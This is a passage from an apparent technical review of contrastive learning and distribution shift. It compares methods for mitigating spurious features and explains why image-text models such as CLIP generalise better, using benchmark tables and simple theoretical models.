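Using only same-domain negatives removed nearly all the domain information but made the digits harder to recognise, so removing a spurious feature does not guarantee that the encoder learns a better one. Colour jitter worked far better than the new temperature, but it requires knowing that colour is the problem. The method is meant for cases where no such augmentation exists, such as scans from a new hospital, but the experiments do not test any of these cases.

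### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can now supply the missing augmentation for backgrounds. Yadav and colleagues cut the object out of each training image and use a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest. Two versions of the same bird form a positive pair, which directly raises invariant connectivity. After contrastive training, they fine-tune the encoder with group DRO.

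The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. Training on the same generated images without the contrastive stage gave 89.6%, so the pairs added about 3 points beyond the gain from the extra data. Using one learning rate for all layers reduced accuracy more, to 85.8%. This suggests that fine-tuning with poorly chosen learning rates can undo what the encoder learned from the pairs.

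### Weighted pairs in medical images

In medical images, the spurious feature is often a trace of treatment or examination, such as a chest tube or a ruler beside a mole. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) ask an expert to annotate ten images per group. They average the features of the annotated images for each value of the spurious attribute, then assign every other image the value whose average is most similar to its own features.

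They then split the positives into three sets, each with its own weight $\alpha_k$ in the supervised contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k|}\sum_{p\in P_k}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(s_{ia}/\tau)}$$

A pair of images from the same patient with the same diagnosis but different spurious attributes gets a weight of 4. The weight is 2 if the attribute is also the same, and 1 if the images share only the diagnosis. For Waterbirds, the bird's species replaces the patient. Training updates only a small network on top of the frozen encoder.

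| Classifier (worst-group accuracy) | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on frozen features | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Linear, groups reweighted | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| Weighted contrastive | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

The reweighted linear classifier is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same features and the same estimated groups. The contrastive loss beat it by only 2 points on X-rays. Nadir and colleagues report larger leads over other published methods, but several of those methods used different encoders. The skin-lesion results are also uncertain, because one group has only 27 test images.

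Label errors can cancel the benefit. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of the estimated spurious labels for skin lesions, worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, below that of the reweighted classifier. Corrupting 20% of the expert's annotations instead gave 58.9%, probably because averaging smooths out some of the mistakes.

### What has to be known in advance

All these methods require some knowledge of the spurious feature, though the amount varies.

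| Method | Information used |
|---|---|
| LateTVG | None in pre-training, then balanced labelled data for the probe |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Class labels and a first model that relies on the spurious feature |
| Tiled negatives | A decision that texture is unwanted |
| Domain-aware temperature | The domain of each image |
| Generated backgrounds | Suitable prompts and group labels |
| Weighted contrastive | Ten annotated images per group |

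Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods that infer the groups still use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that researchers often define groups by spurious features they have identified by hand. A classifier can therefore have high worst-group accuracy across backgrounds and still fail under unusual lighting that nobody labelled.

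Some methods do reasonably well with less information. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), DISC reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds without using group labels in training or validation. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses knowledge of broader classes instead, and reports 85.6% on Waterbirds and 83.0% when the training set has no mismatched birds. Correct-n-Contrast would not suit that last case because it assumes at least one training image from every group.

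### Retraining only the last layer

If some group-labelled images are available, deep feature reweighting is a much simpler option. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network normally, freeze everything except its last layer, and fit a new last layer on data in which all groups are equally common. For Waterbirds, they balance the validation set by cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves about 530 images. They repeat the fit on ten random subsets and average the weights.

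Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 88.5% for Correct-n-Contrast. On CelebA the two methods were about equal, with 88.3% for retraining and 88.8% for Correct-n-Contrast. Retraining had an advantage in this comparison because it learns from the group labels in the validation set, while Correct-n-Contrast uses them only to choose settings. Still, anyone who has those labels could also train on them.

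Yadav and colleagues compared their generated backgrounds with last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, retraining reached 92.3% and the generated backgrounds scored only 0.2 points higher. Their lead was 0.1 points on NICO++, a test with foxes and wolves in new settings. It was much larger on MetaShift (81.7% against 72.8%), where the test images show cats and dogs in a setting absent from the training set.

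Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of trained networks to test whether group robustness methods improve the features themselves. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method they tested beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. The robust methods had mainly changed how the last layer weighted features that ordinarily trained networks had also learned.

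They did not test Correct-n-Contrast, so its pairs may improve the features. Its representations contain less information about the background, which should help when no balanced data is available for retraining. But a high worst-group accuracy is not evidence of better bird features, since training only a new last layer can achieve the same accuracy.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover features that are missing or mixed together. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that paired a simple digit with a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network did not learn the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to recover them. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky found that useful attributes can disappear towards the end of a network, and that retraining on features from all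 layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Le and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on images of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions in the training set. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, which made benign lesions without a patch the new worst group. Some units in the network responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when both were present. Retraining the last layer can change the weight given to such a unit but cannot separate its two responses.

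The contrastive encoders in Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem. The linear probes were trained on balanced data, which amounts to retraining the last layer, but SimSiam's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was still only 42.3%. A supervised encoder trained on the same images reached 83.5% with the same kind of probe. For small datasets without labels, the features themselves are therefore part of the problem, and better pairs or broader pre-training can improve them, while retraining the last layer cannot.

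## Whether image-only contrastive training generalises better than supervised training

Choosing pairs to remove a spurious feature requires some idea of what that feature is. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, give a simple argument for a more general claim, that training without labels produces more robust features. If two features predict the label equally well, a supervised network can rely on either one and need not learn both. A label-free objective depends on the image, so the encoder should learn both features, and a classifier can later use whichever one still predicts the label when the data changes.

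The argument is not conclusive, because the experiments on feature suppression showed that a single easy feature can also be enough to solve the contrastive task. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether label-free encoders keep more features than supervised ones in practice.

### What a new linear classifier can recover

Shi and colleagues compared a supervised network with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four kinds of autoencoder, which learn by rebuilding their input. All eight used the same augmentations, so augmentations cannot explain the differences in their results. Only SimCLR uses negatives, so the experiments test training without labels more than the contrastive loss.

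Poor OOD accuracy can come from the features or from the classifier fitted to them. To separate the two, Shi and colleagues used a form of last-layer retraining, fitting a second linear classifier to each frozen encoder on a small set of OOD images. They call the resulting gain the linear head bias:

$$b = \mathrm{acc}_o(f, c_o) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f, c_i)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $c_i$ is the classifier fitted on the original training images, $c_o$ is the one fitted on OOD images, and $\mathrm{acc}_o$ is accuracy on the OOD test set.

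Two of the datasets are synthetic. Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a plane, and the digit always matches the vehicle in training. CdSprites contains simple shapes whose colour always matches their shape in training. In the OOD images of both datasets, the pairings are random. The other two are real. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from different hospitals, some showing breast cancer, and FMoW contains satellite images from five continents, labelled by type of infrastructure. For these two, the new classifier was trained on 10% of the original OOD test images.

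The table gives OOD accuracy, averaged over the three self-supervised methods. The original classifier's accuracy is the new classifier's accuracy minus the linear head bias. The FMoW figures are for the worst group.

| Task | Self-supervised, original classifier | Self-supervised, new classifier | Supervised, original classifier | Supervised, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (MNIST-CIFAR) | 51.3% | 86.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
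| Shape (CdSprites) | 33.4% | 82.7% | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| Cancer (Camelyon17) | 81.0% | 89.8% | 79.4% | 86.8% |
| Infrastructure (FMoW) | 22.3% | 29.6% | 28.7% | 35.6% |

On the synthetic datasets, every original classifier did about as well as guessing. The self-supervised encoders had learned to represent vehicles and shapes, but classifiers fitted on the original images did not use this information. The supervised encoder had hardly learned to represent them. Autoencoders also did better than supervised training after refitting, with 79.9% on vehicles and 52.5% on shapes, so the advantage does not require a contrastive loss.

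The vehicle result seems to conflict with the CIFAR-MNIST experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which SimCLR mostly failed to learn the photographs. The layout probably explains much of the difference. When the digit is in an extra channel, every crop includes part of it, while a crop of a joined image can leave the digit out. Telling two kinds of vehicle apart is also easier than distinguishing ten classes.

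On real images, self-supervised encoders beat supervised ones by 3 points on Camelyon17 but trailed them by 6 on FMoW. The Camelyon17 lead came from SimCLR (92.7%) and BYOL (89.9%), while SimSiam (86.7%) did no better than supervised training.

The advantage also depended on the strength of the spurious correlation. On CdSprites, self-supervised and supervised encoders did equally well unless colour predicted shape perfectly. Shi and colleagues then selected training images from Camelyon17 and FMoW so that the hospital or region predicted the label perfectly. Self-supervised encoders led by 7.5 points on Camelyon17 (80.9% against 73.4%) and by 1.2 points on FMoW (26.9% against 25.7%). The supervised score on Camelyon17 varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Autoencoders did best on Camelyon17, with 83.1%.

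Shi and colleagues also report shift sensitivity, which is in-distribution accuracy with the original classifier minus OOD accuracy with the new one. On FMoW, the supervised network fell 37.7 points, from 73.3% to 35.6%, and the self-supervised networks fell 9.1 points, from 38.7% to 29.6%. The supervised network lost more because it started much higher, and it was still more accurate after the shift. Unlike effective robustness, shift sensitivity does not correct for differences in starting accuracy.

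### Tests with an ordinary classifier

As part of a larger study of CLIP, Fang and colleagues directly measured the effective robustness of several encoders trained on ImageNet without labels, including SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which matches views by assigning them to the same clusters. The methods use different augmentations and compare images in different ways, but all the encoders had little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts.

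Image-only contrastive encoders can still be less accurate under a shift than supervised ones. SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet was about 7 points below that of a supervised network of the same size. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, that gap corresponds to about 8 points on the new photographs, even though the contrastive encoder is no less robust by this measure.

Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, had somewhat higher effective robustness than the contrastive methods but much lower effective robustness than CLIP. Fang and colleagues do not establish why.

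Two networks can be equally accurate but work differently, so Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) compared networks' mistakes as well as their accuracy in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*. They tested eight contrastive networks, including three sizes of SimCLR, against 24 supervised ones, and used data from more than 130,000 trials with human observers.

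On 12 kinds of image distortion, most of the contrastive networks did no better than the supervised ones. As noise increased, networks of both kinds began to assign nearly every image to a single category, which was "knife" for a supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for three contrastive networks. People spread their errors more evenly over the categories.

The two kinds of network also tended to fail on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 when errors overlap only as much as expected by chance. The score was as high between supervised and contrastive networks as between networks of the same kind. People also made errors similar to each other's, with an average score of 0.32, but neither kind of network made errors like theirs.

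A third test used images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the shape of a cat filled with the texture of an elephant. Most contrastive networks classified these images much more often by texture than by shape, as supervised networks do, while people did the opposite.

SimCLR was a partial exception. It chose texture in 58% to 61% of cases, about as often as the supervised network Inception-V3. It also did much better than the other networks on random noise, low contrast and images with only their fine detail left, although its augmentations included none of these distortions.

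SimCLR's stronger augmentations may explain this better than its loss does. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether class labels cause the preference for texture, since telling apart similarly shaped dog breeds requires attention to texture. Geirhos and colleagues summarise its results as showing that augmentation influenced shape bias more than the training objective or the architecture did. They did not match augmentations across their own networks, so they could not tell whether the augmentations or the loss made SimCLR different.

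### Why both sets of results can be right

The two sides measured different things. Shi et al. measured what a new classifier could recover from the features after training on labelled images from the new distribution. Fang et al. and Geirhos et al. tested classifiers without this extra training. In the synthetic experiments, self-supervised encoders also did no better than supervised ones without it.

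The shifts also differ. When a digit predicts the label perfectly, a supervised network can fit the training labels by learning only the digit. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and probably no single easy feature separates them all, so a supervised network has to learn many features. This would explain why the supervised networks' disadvantage was largest on the most artificial datasets.

Training without labels therefore seems most useful when a spurious feature predicts the label almost perfectly and a few labelled images from the new setting are available. SimSiam's poor results on MetaShift suggest that, even then, the encoder needs enough training data.

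### Unlabelled images from the new domain

Contrastive training can also use unlabelled images from the new setting, which is a more practical advantage. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the labelled images come from one domain, such as sketches, but the classifier has to work in another, such as photographs, where only unlabelled images are available.

Traditional methods try to make the two domains indistinguishable. Domain adversarial neural networks (DANN), for example, train an encoder to classify the labelled images while preventing a second classifier from identifying the domain. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a simpler procedure, training an encoder contrastively on unlabelled images from both domains and then fine-tuning it on the labelled ones. The domains stayed easy to tell apart. On DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other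 pictures, a classifier identified the domain from the contrastive features with 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN.

Their explanation uses the same four-group graph that Hamidieh and colleagues later used for spurious features. Suppose the groups are sketches of clocks, sketches of butterflies, photographs of clocks and photographs of butterflies. Domain now takes the place of background, and class that of bird type, so $s$ is the weight between different classes in one domain and $i$ the weight between domains for one class. As before, $r$ is the weight within a group and $o$ the weight between groups that differ in both respects. Besides a constant feature and the features for domain and class, the graph has a mixed feature, with eigenvalue

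$$\lambda_{\text{mixed}} = r+o-s-i$$

The mixed feature has one sign for clock sketches and butterfly photographs and the opposite sign for the other two groups. An encoder with three outputs keeps the constant and the two strongest of the other three features. If both $s$ and $i$ exceed $o$, the mixed feature is the weakest, so the encoder drops it.

With the weights from the Waterbirds example ($r=10$, $s=4$, $i=2$ and $o=1$), the mixed feature has an eigenvalue of 5, compared with 11 for domain and 7 for class. The encoder then represents domain and class in separate outputs. The labelled images are all sketches, so the domain output is the same for all of them and cannot help separate clocks from butterflies. A maximum-margin classifier therefore uses only the class output, which works equally well for photographs.

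On Waterbirds, a classifier could learn to classify birds by their background if its labelled images came only from the two matching groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Here the labelled images cover both classes within a single domain, which prevents that mistake.

Suppose instead that $i$ is 1 and $o$ is 2, so augmented clock photographs overlap more with butterfly sketches than with clock sketches. The class eigenvalue falls to 5 and the mixed one rises to 7. The encoder keeps the mixed feature, and a classifier trained on sketches gets every photograph wrong.

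Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes. They assume a random graph in which the chance of an edge depends only on the classes and domains of the two images. They also assume that the encoder has one more output than there are classes and minimises the spectral contrastive loss exactly. If $r$ exceeds both $s$ and $i$, and both exceed $o$, the error in the new domain falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images per class and domain. The error also falls as the gap between $o$ and the smaller of $s$ and $i$ grows.

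To check the condition on real images, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart after augmentation and used the error rate to measure overlap. On DomainNet, the error was 27.4% for the same class in different domains, 32.9% for different classes in the same domain, and 25.1% when both differed. The condition held, but the first error was only 2.3 percentage points above the third. On Living-17, where both domains come from ImageNet, the corresponding errors were 36.6%, 21.4% and 19.6%.

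In a more direct test, Shen and colleagues removed the images that connect the domains by training encoders only on the images whose domain was easiest to identify. Accuracy in the new domain was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

The next table compares accuracy in the new domain. SENTRY trains on its own predictions for the unlabelled images. For each of the three alternatives, the table gives the better result from two sets of augmentations. The contrastive method is SwAV in every row except the last, which uses SimCLR.

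| Dataset | Labelled images only | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 37.7% | 45.8% | 31.6% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 75.4% |

Contrastive pre-training matched or beat specialised methods that used the same unlabelled images. Pre-training on additional related domains raised its accuracy to 51.7% on DomainNet and 82.0% on Living-17. Its gain over training on labelled images alone is weaker evidence about the contrastive loss, because that baseline used no images from the new domain.

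*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) combined contrastive pre-training with self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions on unlabelled images. Across eight datasets with distribution shifts, the combination was 3% to 8% more accurate than either method alone. Without a shift, it had no such benefit. The paper's analysis of a simplified model suggests that contrastive features are a good enough starting point for self-training to correct the remaining errors.

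### Guarantees for unseen domains

When no images from the new domain are available, training can only approximate them through augmentation. For example, if the training digits are grey and the new ones are red, randomly colouring the training digits makes them resemble the new ones. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *ArCL* that a low contrastive loss bounds the classification error on the augmented training images, provided that augmentation brings most images of a class close together and the classes' average representations are well separated.

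However, the ordinary loss averages over augmentations, so an encoder can fail badly on a rare one and still have a low loss. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with points $(X_1, X_2)$ whose label depends only on the sign of $X_1$. Augmentation multiplies $X_2$ by a random number. They prove that an encoder's alignment loss can be arbitrarily close to zero even when its error rates for two values of the multiplier are very different.

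Their method, augmentation-robust contrastive learning (ArCL), replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AR}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \sup_{A,A'}\ \|f(A(x)) - f(A'(x))\|^{2}$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are any two augmentations. If this loss is small, a given linear classifier has nearly the same error under every augmentation. In practice, the method creates $m$ views of each image and uses the two least similar ones as the positive pair.

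The guarantee assumes that the encoder changes smoothly with its input and that the shift changes the images but not the correct label for any image. It covers only the domains that the augmentations can produce. Sampling $m$ views also only approximates the worst case. The bound on the approximation error shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters that describe an augmentation. With ten parameters, halving that bound would take about 1,000 times as many views.

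The method still helped with only a few views. Zhao and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear classifiers to altered versions of the dataset. With eight views, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.4% on greyscale images and from 86.3% to 89.0% on random crops. Accuracy also rose from 88.8% to 90.8% on unaltered images. Much of the gain therefore seems to be a general improvement in the features.

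They continued training a MoCo encoder on ImageNet for 50 epochs, with and without the new loss. Average linear-probe accuracy on nine other datasets was 74.4% with the new loss and 72.2% without it, but ImageNet accuracy was 0.8 points lower with it. Averaging over the same number of views gave results similar to the ordinary loss, so choosing the worst pair matters more than using extra views. These tests all fitted a new classifier to each dataset, so they measure transfer rather than a fixed classifier's accuracy under distribution shift.

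Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, take a different approach and describe a shift by how far it moves the average representation of each class. They assume that both images in a positive pair are independent draws from the same hidden class, that every representation has length at most $R$, and that no class average moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the classification loss changes by at most $L$ times any change in its input, the shift adds a penalty of at most $2LR\varepsilon$ to the original guarantee. For representations of length 1 and the logistic loss, moving each class average by 0.1 therefore costs at most 0.2. (The printed theorem subtracts the penalty, but the accompanying discussion treats it as a cost.)

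They tested the idea on a contrastively trained ResNet-34 with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class averages moved further from their original positions, which is unsurprising because the classifier assigns images by comparing them with those original averages. The theory also assumes that positive pairs are independent pictures from the same class, which is unrealistic for SimCLR because its pairs are two crops of the same picture. More importantly, the theory does not predict whether contrastive training makes $\varepsilon$ smaller than supervised training does, so it cannot be used to tell which is more robust.

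### Adversarial perturbations

Evidence from adversarial attacks does not clearly favour either training method. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with attacks that included geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic renditions. On average, the attacks caused errors on 27.9% of the images that contrastive models had classified correctly, compared with 28.4% for other self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones. But the models also differed in size and training data. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a 13.4-point fall in the attacks' success rate, so a threefold difference in size could account for the whole gap between contrastive and supervised models. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the training method matters little compared with model size and data quality. Their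 contrastive models were all image-text models such as CLIP, so the study did not test image-only contrastive encoders such as SimCLR or MoCo. The attacks could also make large, visible changes and did not use the model's weights, so the results may not carry over to tiny perturbations computed from a particular encoder's weights.

### Self-distillation at large scale

More recent image-only models are far more robust than the encoders in these early comparisons. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter vision transformer without labels or captions. The table compares this model with its predecessor DINOv2, Web-DINO (a similar model of about the same size), and two image-text models, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. All scores come from linear probes fitted on ImageNet, with no retraining on the shifted images.

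| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |

DINOv3 gained about 10 points over DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, but only 1.1 on ImageNet itself. It also had the lowest error on corrupted images, at 19.6, compared with 22.7 for Perception Encoder and 24.1 for DINOv2. Released in August 2025, it was the first self-supervised model with results comparable to those of the best image-text and supervised models on these tests.

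However, DINOv3 is a self-distillation model like DINO and uses no negative pairs. Its student also learns to match the teacher's output for hidden patches, and a small extra loss term spreads the representations evenly, much as the uniformity part of a contrastive loss does. DINOv3 is also about six times the size of DINOv2 and was trained on different data, so its gains do not isolate the effect of a contrastive loss.

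Web-DINO is about as large but scored 15.5 points lower on ImageNet-R, so size alone does not explain the gains. The data probably matters a great deal. Siméoni and colleagues selected 1.7 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images to cover a wide range of visual concepts, and added images similar to those in existing datasets. In shorter training runs, their final mixture scored 72.8% on ObjectNet, compared with 70.3% for unselected images from the pool. The mixture also included ImageNet, and one training batch in ten contained only ImageNet images. The supervised models in their comparison learned from 3 to 4 billion labelled images in a different collection, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of labels.

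## Why image-text models such as CLIP resist distribution shift

Image-text models became robust to natural shifts well before image-only ones did. In 2020, hardly any classifier had much effective robustness. Among the more accurate ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, the main exceptions were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, though extra data did not help every model.

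OpenAI's 2021 announcement of the model, *CLIP*, reports that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images, while matching a ResNet-50 on ImageNet itself. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. A model trained on ImageNet would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches, even if it scored 68% on ImageNet.

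CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the size of its training set (400 million images), the range of web sources the images came from, the captions paired with them, its contrastive loss, and its use of text prompts to build the classifier. Fang and colleagues tested each of these differences as a possible cause of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift.

### Size, prompts and the loss

Dataset size is the easiest cause to rule out. When researchers train models on random subsets of one dataset, accuracy falls on both ordinary and shifted images, and the models stay on the same line relating the two accuracies. More images of the same kind therefore raise accuracy without adding effective robustness. A bigger collection from the web usually also contains more kinds of image, so it changes the distribution as well as the size.

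Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They used the original templates, bare class names or random words around the class name, and varied the number of templates from 1 to 80. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the classifier much less accurate. Replacing some of its predictions with random guesses had the same effect. If half the predictions are guesses among 1,000 classes, accuracy roughly halves on both test sets, and so does the difference between the two accuracies.

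The contrastive loss alone is not enough to produce effective robustness, since image-only contrastive encoders trained on ImageNet had little or none. But those encoders were trained without captions, so the result does not show whether contrasting images with captions helps.

### Captions against labels on the same images

A fair test of captions needs images with both captions and class labels. Fang and colleagues built such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions, by tracing ImageNet photographs back to Flickr, the photo-sharing site many of them came from. They recovered the original title, description and tags for 463,622 training images. The text includes the name of the image's ImageNet class in 94% of cases.

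They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and captions, and trained the same encoder with an ordinary classification layer on the images and labels. The table also includes a CLIP model trained on captions that contained only the label, as in "A photo of a {label}".

| Training | Share of images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
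|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr captions | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels | 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Labels as captions | 100% | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |

The caption model's ImageNet accuracy lies between those of the label models trained on 30% and 40% of the images. Interpolating between those two models gives expected scores of about 25%, 12%, 4% and 7% on the four shifted sets. The caption model scored slightly lower than expected on three of them and slightly higher on ObjectNet, so captions did not generally improve robustness.

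A small dataset may not contain enough text to learn language from, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. With that encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

### Robustness without a text encoder

The next experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. Fang and colleagues started from an encoder trained with SimCLR on the images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose caption matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the encoder to predict that class.

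The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet. A classifier can therefore match CLIP's robustness on these images without any model of language, although this one still relied on captions for its labels.

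Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images from the web without paying people to label them consistently. The experiments do not show which property of the images matters.

### Two ways captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that the loss and the captions matter too. In their model, an image and its caption both come from one list of underlying features, plus noise, and both encoders are linear. They also use a simplified, linear version of the contrastive loss. After training, the similarity between an image with features $u$ and a text with features $t$ is approximately

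$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i\,t_j$$

up to a constant factor, where $C_{ij}$ is the average product of feature $i$ in the image and feature $j$ in the caption over the training pairs.

The first mechanism is contrast between members of the same class. Suppose that most photographs of cows show them on grass. Cows vary in shape and colour more than grass does, so grass is the more reliable clue for a supervised classifier. CLIP's loss, however, also pushes each photograph away from the captions of other cows. To match a brown cow with its own caption and not with a black cow's, the encoders have to represent what the cow looks like. Class labels don't require a classifier to distinguish members of a class, so supervised training can merge them.

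Let $y$ be +1 for cows and −1 for another animal. The animal feature $z_a$ has mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The background feature $z_b$ is close to +1 for grass and −1 for other backgrounds, and it matches the class with probability $p$ in training but only half the time in the test. The text prompt describes the average member of the class across all backgrounds, so it contains no background feature. The score for class $y'$ is then

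$$y'\big[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_a + (2p-1)\,z_b\big]$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $p$ close to 1, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. A cow on a beach gets a score of about $2z_a - 1$, which is positive when $z_a$ exceeds 0.5. Since $z_a$ has a mean and standard deviation of 1, the classifier gets 69% of these images right. It gets 93% right for cows on grass, so its average accuracy is 81%. A classifier that ignored the background would reach 84%. Under the same assumptions, supervised learning gets at most two thirds of all test images right, and at most one third of the test images with a mismatched background.

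This advantage depends on the captions. If the captions mention cows without describing them, the $\sigma^2$ term disappears, both weights equal 1, and accuracy on cows away from grass falls to 50%. Describing the variation in the grass makes almost no difference.

The second mechanism is feature sharing between classes. If every photograph labelled "tree" has green leaves, a supervised classifier cannot separate being a tree from being green. But photographs of wolves may have bare trees in the background, and if their captions mention the trees, CLIP can learn that trees need not be green.

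Here the model has $m$ pairs of classes. Each class has a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size $\alpha$, which always occur together in training. Both also appear in the other classes, independently of each other and at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual size. Xue and colleagues prove that zero-shot CLIP classifies every shifted image correctly if

$$\beta^2 m > \frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta} - 1 + \beta^2$$

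In the example with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, supervised learning classifies at most 60% of the shifted images correctly. The condition then requires $m$ to exceed 1,792, or more than 3,584 classes. ImageNet has fewer, although a web-scale dataset could plausibly contain that many concepts.

The captions also have to mention features unrelated to the main subject. With 4,000 pairs of classes in this example, they would need to mention each such feature about 45% of the time, and if they mention it less often, accuracy is at most 50%. Web captions are probably much less complete. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AspectCLIP* that these captions typically describe only one aspect of an image, and give the example of a picture of an old aeroplane covered in graffiti whose caption refers only to digital art.

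Xue and colleagues first tested these ideas by training models to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using images with red or blue backgrounds and simulated captions. The background colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images. When tested on randomly coloured backgrounds, models trained contrastively with captions that specified the exact digit were more accurate than supervised models. Vaguer descriptions of the digit reduced this accuracy considerably, but vaguer descriptions of the colour had little effect.

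In experiments with MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, two collections of captioned images, models trained with captions had higher effective robustness than supervised models on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Replacing the captions with labels reduced this robustness. In a separate experiment, removing the contrast between images and texts of the same class also reduced robustness.

### Where the two accounts conflict

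Fang and colleagues agree with Xue and colleagues that contrastive training should add no robustness when captions only name the class. Fang and colleagues think more detailed captions also add little or none, whereas Xue and colleagues think they add a great deal.

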